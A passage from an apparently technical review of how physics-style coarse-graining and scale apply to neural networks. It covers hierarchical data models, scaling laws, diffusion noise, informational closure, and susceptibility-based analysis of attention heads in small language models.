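| The first two letters are ab, or ba | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| The first two are ab, or ba, and the third is a | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The third and fourth letters form a pair, and the lower rules never repeat a letter within a pair, so an a in third place rules out an a in fourth. The first letter is in the other pair and can affect the fourth only through the top symbol, so its influence is weaker. That influence would vanish if the upper rules allowed every combination of hidden symbols. Correlations between neighbours therefore reveal the lower rules, and correlations between distant letters reveal the upper ones.

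The strings ab and ba have exactly the same effect on the fourth letter. A learner can discover from this that they are synonyms and replace both with p. This coarse-graining step introduces no error, because once we know the hidden symbol, knowing which synonym was chosen doesn't help us predict the rest of the string.

### How much data each level requires

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, calculated these correlations for large random hierarchies. If two tokens first share an ancestor at level $\ell$, their typical correlation shrinks by a factor of $m$ for each extra level. Sampling noise in a dataset of $P$ examples shrinks as $1/\sqrt P$. With $v$ symbols at each level, correlations at level $\ell$ rise above the noise when $P$ reaches about

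$$P_\ell = \frac{v\,m^{2\ell-1}}{1 - m/v^{s-1}}$$

Transformers were trained to predict the last token of strings from a three-level hierarchy with $s = 2$, $v = 32$ and $m = 8$. The formula gives thresholds of about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million examples, so each level needs 64 times as much data as the one below. The loss fell in steps at training-set sizes close to these thresholds, and the transformers learned the lowest level first.

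Cagnetta and Wyart also tested what the networks discard by training convolutional networks on a four-level hierarchy, then changing the expansion of a hidden symbol while keeping the symbol the same. In networks trained on too little data, this altered the activations about as much as replacing the symbol did. In networks trained on more data than the threshold for that level, activations in the later layers hardly changed. These networks had kept the hidden symbol and discarded the choice of expansion, which is much stronger evidence of implicit coarse-graining than the block-like weights in Boltzmann machines. However, the networks were designed so that their layers matched the hierarchy.

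The order of learning depends on the task as well as the data. In their 2023 experiments, Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks to name the top symbol, a label with $n_c$ possible values. Deep networks needed about $n_c m^L$ examples for $L$ levels, and they learned all the levels together. Higher-level symbols correlate more strongly with the label, so a dataset large enough to link the lowest-level groups to the label is also large enough for networks to learn the higher symbols. With $n_c = m = 8$ and three levels, about 4,100 examples out of a possible 16.8 million are enough. Networks with one hidden layer needed a sizeable fraction of all the possible data, and deep networks in the lazy regime also failed to exploit the hierarchy. A fixed set of kernel eigenmodes would therefore poorly describe how a network learns such data.

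### Predictions for real text

Nobody has a complete list of rules for English, but researchers can measure how correlations in text weaken with distance. Cagnetta and Wyart found that correlations between characters in Shakespeare's plays fall roughly as the distance to the power −1.4. Their argument implies that a network limited to $t$ characters of context should stop improving once its training set reaches a size proportional to $t^{2.8}$. Transformers trained on the plays matched this prediction, and a test on Wikipedia articles gave a similar result.

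Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, extended the argument to scaling laws. Suppose correlations between tokens fall with distance $n$ as $n^{-\beta}$. Sampling noise then hides everything beyond a horizon $n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$. Suppose also that the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous $n$, approaches its limit as $n^{-\gamma}$. If a network quickly learns everything within its horizon, its excess loss falls as

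$$(n^*)^{-\gamma} \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

| | TinyStories (synthetic children's stories) | WikiText (Wikipedia articles) |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| $\gamma$ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Predicted exponent of the loss, $\gamma/(2\beta)$ | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Extra data needed to double the horizon | 3.4 times | 3.7 times |

The predicted exponents agree well with the learning curves of small transformers. This improves on simply measuring a scaling law, although the prediction isn't made entirely in advance, since $\gamma$ is estimated from networks already trained on the same text. In these experiments the horizon reached only a few tens of tokens. Current models use far longer contexts, and nobody knows whether the rule still holds there.

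These results support treating context length as a scale axis, with a cutoff set by the amount of data. They are weaker evidence for a hierarchy, because the 2026 theory uses only the two power laws. A tree can produce such laws, but other structures might too.

A more direct test is to build a language model in the shape of a tree. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) did this in *What's in a Tree?* with a network that merges neighbouring positions at each layer, so a window of 32 positions shrinks to 17, then 9, 5, 3 and 2. The network learns from text what each merged position should represent. On TinyStories, it predicted about as well as the best models for windows of up to about eight tokens, but fell behind deep transformers on longer ones. Das and colleagues suggest better training methods might close the gap. Another possibility is that merging neighbours describes phrases well but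 longer passages poorly.

### Noise as a built-in scale

In a diffusion model, where noise level is the scale axis, the forward process turns a clean image $x_0$ into

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\eta$$

where $\eta$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ runs from 0 to its maximum $T$. The backward process is the denoising that the network learns.

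Cotler and Rezchikov (2023), in *Renormalizing Diffusion Models*, showed that standard continuous renormalization schemes are themselves diffusion processes. In one such scheme, a field $\phi$ with a value at each point changes as

$$d\phi = \Delta\phi\,dt + dB$$

The term $\Delta\phi$ pulls each value towards the average of its neighbours, and $dB$ adds noise. Smoothing for time $t$ multiplies the amplitude of a ripple of wavenumber $k$ by $e^{-k^2t}$, so a ripple half as wide fades four times as fast. Fine detail therefore turns into noise first, and a network trained on the reverse process generates coarse structure before fine. It produces new details with the right statistics rather than recovering the ones that the forward process erased.

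Ordinary diffusion models add noise to each pixel independently, without the smoothing term. Cotler and Rezchikov say that such models therefore do not implement renormalization in their sense. Fine detail in images still tends to vanish first, but this order comes from the data. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that fine-scale variations in natural images are weaker than broad ones, so the same noise hides them sooner.

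Cotler and Rezchikov tested their method on simple two-dimensional field theories rather than photographs. The network learned how basic quantities such as the mass change with scale under the scheme above, but a second standard scheme was hard to learn.

### The noise level at which an image loses its class

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, tested what noise removes from real images. They added noise up to a time $t$ to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into classes, and had a diffusion model remove it. They then compared each original with the new image using a separate image classifier, treating its early layers as a measure of low-level features and its output as a measure of class.

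With a little noise, only details such as an animal's eyes changed. Around $t = T/2$, the similarity of the classifier's outputs dropped sharply, which means the new image usually belonged to another class. The similarity in the early layers declined smoothly and, after that drop, was the highest of any layer. In one example, a dog became a jaguar that kept the dog's paws and ears.

Beyond the critical noise level, some low-level features outlast the class, so noise does not remove detail strictly from fine to coarse. This complicates its use as a scale. An analyst who kept only what survives the noise would, for example, keep a dog's paws but lose the information that the image shows a dog.

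Sclocchi and colleagues explain the transition with the random hierarchy model. Let $p$ be the average probability that an ideal observer, who knows all the rules, gives to the correct symbol at one level, using only the noisy data below it. One level up, the probability is approximately

$$p' = \frac{A + c f\,(1-A)}{A + f\,(1-A)}, \qquad A = p^s, \quad c = \frac{m-1}{mv-1}, \quad f = \frac{m}{v^{s-1}}$$

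Here $A$ is the probability that all $s$ symbols in a string are right if their errors are independent, and $c$ is the share of the other allowed strings that are synonyms of the correct one. The last quantity, $f$, is the fraction of possible strings of length $s$ that the rules allow. If it is small, few wrong strings are plausible, so neighbouring symbols can correct each other's errors. For $v = 32$, $m = 8$ and $s = 2$, two slightly different noise levels lead to opposite results:

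| Levels above the data | $p$, less noise | $p$, more noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

A random guess would be right with probability 0.03. A fixed point at 0.29 lies between the two starting values, and nearby values move away from it, so a small difference in noise determines whether the observer can recover the class. This works like a renormalization flow, with the level of the tree as the scale. The same map applies at every step, which avoids a problem with using network depth as the scale. The transition exists only if $sf$ is less than 1. Otherwise, even slight noise erases the class in a deep enough tree.

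The sharp loss of class was found in real images, although the result relies on a classifier's layers to stand in for the hierarchy. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) adds evidence that when the noising process runs to 60–70% of its full length, near the class transition, the resulting changes become correlated across the whole image, as physicists would expect at a critical point.

### Clusters and tokens

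In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), Brill proposes a model of data without an explicit grammar. The model uses percolation theory, which studies the clusters that form when points are linked at random. With few links, the points form many separate clusters, but above a critical density of links, one cluster dominates.

Brill treats the clusters as parts of a dataset. Below the threshold, the data split into subtasks whose sizes follow a power law, and a network with more data or more parameters can learn smaller subtasks. The total error from the unlearned subtasks follows a power law, much as it does for unlearned kernel eigenmodes. Above the threshold, a network improves by approximating one large structure more finely. Brill's theory predicts that the error falls as a power law in both cases, which unites two earlier explanations of scaling laws.

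The experiments used regression models trained on simulated percolation data, so they don't establish which case, if either, describes real text or images. Greenspan and colleagues also point to code that Brill released in 2026 for generating hierarchical synthetic datasets. PIRAMID's branching clusters are data of this kind.

For language, Greenspan and colleagues mention another candidate, the tokenization scale from David Berman and Alexander Stapleton's *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026). Byte-pair encoding, a common tokenizer, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. It might first join "t" and "h", and later "th" and "e". The number of merges could serve as a scale, running from characters to words and common phrases.

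Each tokenizer merge shortens the sequence of tokens, as decimation shortens a chain of spins. But tokenization is reversible, so it discards nothing. It moves short-range patterns into a larger vocabulary, and the analyst would still have to decide which differences between tokens to ignore. Engineers also fix the tokenizer before training, so this scale describes the network's input and may not match how the network organizes it.

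### Looking for the hierarchy inside language models

Cagnetta and Wyart cite studies that found word classes and sentence structure in the activations of language models, and others that found the rules of artificial grammars in transformers trained on those grammars. Language models therefore represent some of the hierarchy in their data. However, Cagnetta and Wyart also cite work in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical and a non-hierarchical explanation, and transformers did not consistently learn the hierarchical one.

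To show that a language model's scale comes from the data, researchers would need to repeat the synonym experiment on real text, swapping phrases that are equivalent at a given level and finding the layer at which the activations stop changing. The 2023 paper proposed testing language models in this way, but the later experiments on Shakespeare, Wikipedia and TinyStories measured losses and correlations, not activations. The test is harder to design for English than for a random hierarchy because real sentences vary in shape, some expansions are much more common than others, and the same phrase can have several meanings. An experimenter would therefore first have to decide which phrases count as synonyms.

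## How to choose a scale

The schemes proposed so far define "fine" and "coarse" differently for a network. Peraza Coppola and colleagues write that deep learning has no precise or agreed notion of scale. Greenspan and colleagues think that if networks have a single natural scale, it probably combines several that researchers can already measure.

| Scale | What a step removes | Rescaling step | What counts as near | Strongest evidence |
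|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer depth | Values in earlier layers, or directions in which small changes die out | None | Adjacent layers, with no distance within a layer | In Llama 3.1 8B, small changes survive the whole network in only about 7 of 4,096 directions |
| Kernel eigenmodes | Modes with small eigenvalues | Yes, by relabelling the remaining modes | Similar eigenvalues, although each mode interacts with all the others | The theory predicts a simulated linear model's error in each mode |
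| Neurons | Differences between neighbours on a constructed chain | None that is independent of how one defines a block | Strong coupling through the loss | Two fitted numbers reproduce five exponents to within 10% |
| Parameters | Combinations of weights that the data can't resolve | None | Similar predictions | Deleting over half the weights in an autoencoder's compressing half barely affected its output |
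| Data | The choice among synonyms | Implicit, since hidden symbols become the new letters | Position in the text or image | Later layers of networks trained on enough data ignore swapped synonyms |
| Noise | Detail too weak to stand out from the noise | Signal strength only | Neighbouring pixels, if the scheme includes smoothing | Photographs abruptly change class about halfway through the noising process |

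Most of these schemes have no full rescaling step. They can still shorten a description, but they can't classify disturbances as relevant or irrelevant.

The results in the last column can't be used to rank the scales, because each comes from a different system and concerns a different quantity. None of these experiments made a fair comparison, which would mean coarse-graining one trained network along two scales, keeping the same number of variables each time, and testing which description better predicts the same observable.

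### Locality

In physics, a common sign of a poor coarse-graining is that it destroys locality. The standard example is removing every second spin, in a checkerboard pattern, from the two-dimensional Ising model on a square grid. The remaining spins form a new square grid at 45 degrees to the old one. If the original grid is at its critical coupling, $K = 0.441$, summing over the removed spins gives a coupling of 0.275 between nearest neighbours on the new grid, 0.137 between diagonal neighbours, and −0.036 among the four spins around each removed site.

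The second step is much harder because the spins to be removed interact with one another through the diagonal coupling, so we can't sum over them one at a time. An exact answer still exists, but Greenspan and colleagues note that it couples remaining spins that are far apart. An analyst who checked only the observables would approve of the exact scheme, even though its output is harder to use than the original grid.

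Whether an operation is local also depends on which variables we use. We can describe a row of spins by listing the spins or by listing the places where neighbouring spins differ. The row $+++++$ has no such places. Adding one after the third spin gives $+++--$, and in a longer row it would flip every spin beyond that point. A local change to the list of places is therefore a non-local change to the spins.

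Physicists can describe the critical Ising model with either spins or variables called fermions. According to Greenspan and colleagues, blurring the fermions over short distances is a natural, local way to coarse-grain. The same procedure is well defined in terms of spins, but it is non-local. By analogy, long-range interactions among neurons don't prove that a network lacks a local description, since neurons may be the wrong variables. This also makes it hard to rule out a local description.

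Greenspan and colleagues also give a reason to worry less about the choice of scale. In physics, many notions of scale lead to the same large-scale theory, and a scheme that leads to this theory usually still does after small changes. In the Ising chain, for instance, we could keep every third spin instead of every second. The rule becomes $\tanh K' = (\tanh K)^3$, so a coupling of 1 falls in one step to 0.47 instead of 0.66. Both schemes end with independent spins, and both give a correlation length of 3.67 original spacings at each step before that.

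This argument offers only limited reassurance for networks, because it concerns the end of the flow, whereas Greenspan and colleagues want to stop earlier, at the scale of a chosen observable. Two schemes with the same limit can still give very different descriptions before they reach it, and a middle level would have to be found there. Greenspan also acknowledged in the 2025 roadmap that in some physical problems only one of several schemes gives useful predictions.

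### The dispute over direction

Researchers can also disagree about which end of a scale is the fine one. In the roadmap, a network begins with a coarse description of its data, and training adds finer structure that helps it handle unfamiliar inputs. An interpreter then removes detail to recover a coarse description that people can understand. If this retraces the path the network took in training, the interpreter has in some sense reverse-engineered what the network learned.

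Brill argued that the roadmap had fine and coarse reversed. For a network that labels images, Brill treated the data as the fine end and the label as the coarse end, because the network compresses a detailed input into a short output. The network can generalize to new images because it discards details that don't affect the label.

Greenspan replied that the answer depends on whether the process is training or inference. Training starts from a simplified picture and adds detail. Greenspan agreed that during inference, when the trained network processes an input, each layer can give a coarser version of the last, with irrelevant features averaged away. But Greenspan added that one can also see inference as refinement, in which each layer becomes more structured and picks up finer or more abstract details.

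Distinguishing training from inference resolves most of the dispute, because a network can learn during training to tell more breeds of dog apart and still discard the background of every photograph it classifies. The suggestion about refinement is less satisfactory. If both losing and gaining detail count as renormalization, no measurement of the layers could contradict the theory. Haggi-Mani and Rish's small networks, for example, lost effective rank with depth in some cases and gained it in others, so a scheme has to predict in advance which will happen.

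Even in training, whether a network moves from coarse to fine or the reverse depends on the choice of scale. As the training set grows, a wide network learns broad kernel eigenmodes before finer ones, so it moves from coarse to fine. But Cagnetta and Wyart's transformers learned short-range rules before long-range ones, so they moved from fine to coarse in terms of distance in the text.

The direction also determines where to look for universality. Magnets with different microscopic details become alike at large scales. In Peraza Coppola and colleagues' theory, by contrast, networks are most alike at the fine end, where the Gaussian fixed point lies, and differ increasingly towards the coarse modes.

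### Scales and control settings

Greenspan and colleagues class a network's width, its learning rate, the size of the dataset and the variance of the initial weights as control parameters rather than scales. Researchers often vary the width or learning rate and plot how the network's behaviour changes, which can make these settings look like scales.

Removing spins from an Ising chain gives a shorter description of the same magnet, whereas heating the chain changes the magnet's properties. If we start with a coupling of $K = 1$ and remove every second spin, the new coupling is 0.66, but the correlation length is still 3.67 original spacings. We could get the same coupling by heating the original chain, but that would reduce the correlation length to 1.84 spacings.

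Retraining a network with a different width or learning rate is like heating the magnet. The 2025 roadmap was less strict and described the learning rate as another type of coarse-graining. This is partly reasonable, because noisier training can blur small differences between weights. But the blurring happens during training, so an analyst can't apply it to a finished network.

Dataset size can be either a control setting or the resolution of a description, depending on whether the analyst has to retrain the network. It sets the cutoff for kernel eigenmodes, and in Berman and colleagues' Bayesian scheme, removing observations is itself the coarse-graining. With this scheme, an analyst can compute the Fisher information of a finished network and then ask which differences fewer observations could resolve, so the number of observations sets the resolution. If the analyst instead trains a second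 network on less data, dataset size is a control setting.

### Levels that predict themselves

An analyst still needs a rule for choosing a scale. The third test for a middle level, that a description should predict itself, could serve as one. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defines this test exactly and compares a level that passes it to software. When a program adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on what individual electrons in the computer are doing.

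Let $X$ be the fine description of a system that changes over time, and let $Z$ be a coarse description computed from it. The coarse level has *informational closure* if

$$I(Z_{\text{past}};\,Z_{\text{future}}) = I(X_{\text{past}};\,Z_{\text{future}})$$

for a future of any length, where the past includes the present. Here $I$ is mutual information, the quantity that Koch-Janusz and Ringel used to choose their coarse spins. The right-hand side can't be smaller than the left, because anyone who knows $X$ can work out $Z$. The difference between the two sides measures, in bits, how much predictive information the coarse description has lost.

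Two small Markov chains illustrate the rule. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain here has four states, and each state has two equally likely next states. An analyst merges states 1 and 2 into A and states 3 and 4 into B.

| Current state | Coarse state now | First chain moves to | Next coarse state | Second chain moves to | Next coarse state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
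| 1 | A | 3 or 4 | B | 1 or 2 | A |
| 2 | A | 3 or 4 | B | 3 or 4 | B |
| 3 | B | 1 or 2 | A | 1 or 2 | A |
| 4 | B | 1 or 2 | A | 3 or 4 | B |

The first chain alternates between A and B, so someone who sees only the letters can predict the next letter with certainty. Knowing whether the current state is 1 or 2 wouldn't improve the prediction, so the merger has informational closure.

In the second chain, either letter can follow either letter. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the letters look like fair coin flips, no matter how long the sequence is. But someone who sees the numbers can predict the next letter perfectly, because states 1 and 3 always lead to A and states 2 and 4 always lead to B. Merging the states therefore loses one bit of predictive information at each step. An analyst who sees only the letters would have no sign of this loss and might wrongly conclude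 that the system is random.

A different grouping of the second chain exposes a weakness in the rule. If the analyst merges 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, the next state is equally likely to be in either group, whatever the current state. Knowing the exact state is then no more useful for predicting the next group than knowing the current group, so the merger has closure, but only because neither gives any information about the next group. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that pure noise passes the test, as does a description that gives every state the same label. They therefore also build the simplest model that predicts each level as well as possible. For noise or a constant label, this model has only one state, which marks the level as trivial.

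Closure has two useful consequences. First, Rosas and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a form of causal closure. If the fine description is complete, setting the coarse variables controls the coarse future as fully as setting every fine variable. This would matter to an engineer steering a network at the coarse level. Second, if each coarse state depends only on the current fine state, coarse-graining the best model of the fine level gives the best model of the coarse level, which is what renormalization is supposed to achieve.

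One of their examples is a neural network, although a very different one from a language model. A Hopfield network has $n$ neurons that are each $+1$ or $-1$, and it stores $m$ patterns as memories. Write $p_i^\mu$ for the value of neuron $i$ in pattern $\mu$. The connection between neurons $i$ and $j$ has weight $\frac1n\sum_\mu p_i^\mu p_j^\mu$. If the neurons currently have values $x_i$, then the total input to neuron $j$ is

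$$h_j = \sum_\mu p_j^\mu Z^\mu, \qquad Z^\mu = \frac1n\sum_i p_i^\mu x_i$$

$Z^\mu$ measures how closely the network's state matches pattern $\mu$. The inputs $h_j$ determine the probabilities of the next state, so the $m$ values of $Z^\mu$ predict their own future values as well as the states of all $n$ neurons could. There are usually far fewer patterns than neurons, and each coarse variable has a clear meaning. But the example works because a designer knew the patterns in advance and used a formula to choose the weights.

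Closure can rule out some levels, but more than one may remain. Rosas and colleagues describe a random walk on a network of tightly knit communities. Under their assumptions, the walker's current community forms a closed level, and so does the size of that community, which is coarser. An analyst would have to choose between them based on the question being studied. Among the schemes in the table, replacing synonyms with their hidden symbol passes the closure test, while Chen and colleagues' two couplings between neurons fail it.

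To apply the rule to a language model, we would first have to decide what counts as time. If each layer is a time step, the full set of activations at one layer exactly determines the next, so the coarse variables would also have to determine their own next values exactly. The layers also have different weights, whereas Rosas and colleagues assume that a system's statistics stay the same over time. Treating each token as a time step might fit that assumption better, but the fine description would then have to include everything the model can still access from earlier tokens. Rosas and colleagues say that their theory is not straightforward to apply to data from large systems, mainly because the predictive models it requires can be very large and hard to estimate.

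## Measuring how network components respond to changes in the data

An analyst needs a candidate coarse description before using a closure test to evaluate it. A practical way to find candidates is to disturb the system slightly and see which parts respond together. Physicists do this to a magnet by applying a weak field. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) do it to a language model by slightly changing its data.

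### Susceptibility in a magnet

A magnet's *susceptibility* is the change in its magnetization per unit of a weak applied field. In the Ising chain, we can add a field $H$ that favours $+1$ for every spin, so that the probability of an arrangement is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(K\sum_i s_i s_{i+1} + H\sum_i s_i\Big)$$

Without the field, each spin averages zero. A weak field raises the average to about $\chi H$, where

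$$\chi = \sum_j \langle s_i s_j\rangle = \sum_{n=-\infty}^{\infty} (\tanh K)^{|n|} = e^{2K}$$

At $K=0$ the spins respond independently and $\chi$ is 1. At $K=1$ the field also affects each spin through its neighbours and $\chi$ is 7.39, so a field of 0.01 produces an average of about 0.074. The formula uses the correlations of the chain without a field, so a physicist can predict the response by observing how the undisturbed chain fluctuates. Susceptibility can also be negative, as in copper, which develops a weak magnetization against the field.

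### From fields to data

A trained network has one fixed setting of its weights, $w^*$, and so doesn't fluctuate. Baker and colleagues supply the fluctuations by considering all the settings near $w^*$ and giving each one a probability

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-n\beta\,L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w-w^*\|^2\Big)$$

This distribution is the *local posterior*. $L$ is the loss on the training data, $n\beta$ sets how strongly a higher loss reduces a setting's probability, and $\gamma$ sets how tightly the distribution is concentrated around $w^*$.

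The loss restricted to one component $C$, usually an attention head, takes the place of the magnetization. All the weights outside $C$ keep their trained values, and $\phi_C(w) = L(w) - L(w^*)$ measures how much changing $C$'s weights raises the loss. The average of $\phi_C$ is small if those weights can change a lot without raising the loss much.

In place of the field, a fraction $h$ of the training data gives way to *probe data*, which might be legal text or a single token in a single context. The loss becomes $L + h\,\Delta L$, where $\Delta L$ is the loss on the probe data minus the ordinary loss. This multiplies the probability of each setting by $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}$, or roughly $1 - n\beta h\,\Delta L$, so after normalization the new average is

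$$\langle\phi_C\rangle_h \approx \frac{\langle\phi_C\rangle - n\beta h\,\langle\phi_C\,\Delta L\rangle}{1 - n\beta h\,\langle\Delta L\rangle} \approx \langle\phi_C\rangle - n\beta h\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C,\Delta L)$$

The susceptibility is the rate of change with $h$, divided by $n\beta$:

$$\chi_C = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C,\Delta L)$$

As with the magnet, the right-hand side involves only the undisturbed system, so an analyst can estimate the responses to thousands of changes in the data without retraining the network.

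For a single token, Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average and interpret the sign of the result. A negative value means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less likely. This suggests that the head helps to predict the token, which they call *expression*. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token less likely, which they call *suppression*.

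### A network with one weight

Suppose that a network has a single weight, with loss $L = \tfrac12 a w^2$ and $w^*=0$, and that the loss on the probe data is $\tfrac12 b(w-c)^2$. The local posterior is a Gaussian with variance $v = 1/(n\beta a+\gamma)$. Since $w$ and $w^2$ are uncorrelated in a Gaussian centred on zero, only the $w^2$ terms contribute, and

$$\chi = -\tfrac12\,a\,(b-a)\,v^2$$

With $a=10$, $b=20$ and the values that Baker and colleagues used for their transformer, $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$, the variance is 1/600, the average of $\phi$ is 0.0083 and $\chi$ is about −0.00014. Replacing 1% of the data with probe data therefore lowers the average of $\phi$ by about 0.5%. The average falls because the probe data constrain the weight more tightly than the original data did, which reduces its variance.

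The susceptibility doesn't depend on $c$, the position of the probe data's own optimum. Two sets of probe data that pull the weight in opposite directions therefore have the same susceptibility if their losses are equally curved. A real loss isn't exactly quadratic, so the direction of the pull can have some effect, but this observable mainly measures how strongly the data constrain a component.

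### Sampling and singular learning theory

Nobody can calculate these averages exactly for a large network, so Baker and colleagues estimate them with *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD). The algorithm starts at $w^*$ and takes small steps downhill, with added noise that stops it from settling:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\Big] + \sqrt{\epsilon}\;\xi_t$$

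Here $\epsilon$ is the step size, $\xi_t$ is Gaussian noise, and the gradient comes from a small random batch of data. The analyst records the relevant losses along the path and computes their covariances. Baker and colleagues ran four paths for each component, with 200 draws per path, or 100 when they measured individual tokens.

Taking more draws reduces random error but not the error from using a finite step. With their step size of 0.001, the sampled variance in the one-weight example would be about 18% too large and the susceptibility about 38% too large. The settings matter even more in bigger models. Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B, standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical magnitude and changed the model's predictions, so the sampled distribution was too wide to be local.

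The choice of observable comes from *singular learning theory*, Sumio Watanabe's account of Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same predictions. The central quantity here is the *local learning coefficient* $\lambda$, which measures how many parameter directions the data constrain. As $\delta$ decreases, the volume of nearby parameter settings with loss within $\delta$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\delta^\lambda$.

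If the loss rises quadratically in all $d$ directions, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. If the loss is $(u+v)^2$, it depends only on the sum of the two weights, so the low-loss settings form a strip and $\lambda$ is 1/2 instead of 1. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power contributes 1/4, and a direction with no effect contributes nothing. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes $\lambda$ as the number of bits needed to specify a setting that halves the remaining distance to the minimum loss.

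The learning coefficient is usually estimated as $n\beta$ times the average rise in loss over the local posterior. When only one component varies, this estimate equals $n\beta\langle\phi_C\rangle$, so a susceptibility is roughly the rate at which a component's learning coefficient changes with the data. The estimate depends on the settings. In the one-weight example it is $30 \times 0.0083 = 0.25$, half the true value of 1/2, because $\gamma$ confines the weight as much as the data does.

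### The response matrix

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads, and no MLPs. The model was trained on the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. Earlier work had identified what many of the heads do, so the researchers could check their results against those findings.

They drew 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, including code, patents and emails, and measured each head's susceptibility to each token in its context. The results form a *response matrix* with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions that account for most of the variation. Each direction pairs a pattern across heads with a pattern across tokens.

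In the table, head 1:6 is head 6 of layer 1, counting from zero. The researchers analysed the two layers separately.

| Direction | Share of variance, layer 0 | Share of variance, layer 1 | Pattern across heads | Pattern across tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | All heads respond alike | Word endings, repeated phrases and closing brackets against word starts and spaces |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | 0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6 and 1:7 against the rest | Repeated phrases against word endings |
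| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Includes the known bracket heads 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5 | Closing brackets stand out |

The main result is the second direction, which singles out exactly the five heads of the known *induction circuit*, which continues repeated phrases. If "the cat" appeared earlier and the text reaches "the" again, heads in layer 0 supply information about current and previous tokens, and heads 1:6 and 1:7 use it to predict "cat". Heads on the other side of the second direction, such as 1:0 to 1:5, mostly help to predict common short phrases. Picking three heads in layer 0 and two in layer 1 at random would give the right five about once in 1,568 attempts.

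The pattern also recurred in three more training runs, but with different heads. The induction heads were 1:6 and 1:7 in the original network, 1:0 in the second run, and 1:1 and 1:3 in the fourth. A useful middle level should be stable in this way, with the same group reappearing even when its members are in different positions.

The third direction is less clear. It also includes head 1:4, whose role is uncertain.

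Baker and colleagues connect the first direction to word segmentation, the problem of finding where words begin and end. But part of this direction may come from how they estimate the covariance. They vary only the head's own weights when estimating $\langle\phi_C\,\Delta L\rangle$, but every weight in the network when estimating $\langle\Delta L\rangle$. This adds a term to each susceptibility, equal to $\langle\phi_C\rangle$ times the extra effect on the token of disturbing the rest of the network. Much of that extra effect is the same for every head, so the term would make all the heads appear to respond alike.

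The term would also be most positive for tokens whose predictions suffer most from general damage to the network. Word endings and repeated phrases are plausible examples, because a trained network predicts them well and its predictions have more room to get worse. Repeating the analysis with both averages taken over the head's own variations would show how much of the first direction is real. This problem affects the second direction less because that direction depends on differences between heads.

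Baker and colleagues also compared susceptibilities with *ablation*, which removes a head's output and measures the change in loss. For the two heads and two datasets they plotted, the correlation was negligible. The two methods therefore measure different things, so ablation can't be used to check susceptibilities.

### Watching the structure form

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same network through training. Each token has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, so it is a point in 16 dimensions. They plotted these points with UMAP, which flattens high-dimensional data in a way that tends to keep neighbours together.

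Early in training, the picture was a long, thin body because the first direction accounted for 98.81% of the variance. By the end, that share had fallen to 95.19%. The body thickened as the induction circuit formed, and tokens from repeated phrases moved to one side. The researchers also noticed a group of spaces and line breaks growing out of the main body, which earlier studies of this network had missed. They named this group the *spacing fin* and linked it to counting spaces.

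All four training runs produced a similar layout, with the same kinds of token in the same regions. This is encouraging, but the evidence is largely a visual comparison of the plots. Wang and colleagues warn that UMAP doesn't preserve large-scale structure and makes data look more evenly spread than it is. They limit their claims to features that depend on which points are close together, and support those claims with the average susceptibilities of each kind of token. These averages are better evidence than the plots, although the researchers chose the kinds of token themselves.

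### Clusters in Pythia-14M

A few hand-picked patterns would cover little of what a more capable model does, so Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, used the susceptibilities themselves to find groups of tokens. They measured susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, and removed the uniform part of the response. They then linked each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with low *conductance*, which is roughly the share of a group's links that lead outside it.

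The search found 510 clusters. Some separate uses of the same token by function. Asterisks that mean multiplication are in different clusters from those that mark italics, and the opening bracket in $f(x)$ is separate from one in a list of options. Other clusters group different tokens that have the same function, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. The researchers examined 30 randomly chosen clusters, and in most of them one theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

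About half the clusters, 259 of the 510, also matched a feature that sparse autoencoders had found in the larger Pythia-70M. The autoencoders were trained on activations, while the clusters came from changes to weights, so the overlap is reasonable evidence that both methods pick up real regularities.

Gordon and colleagues tested whether the original clusters persist at larger scales by computing new susceptibilities in models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters' conductance stayed well below 1 in every model, whereas random sets of tokens had a conductance of about 1.

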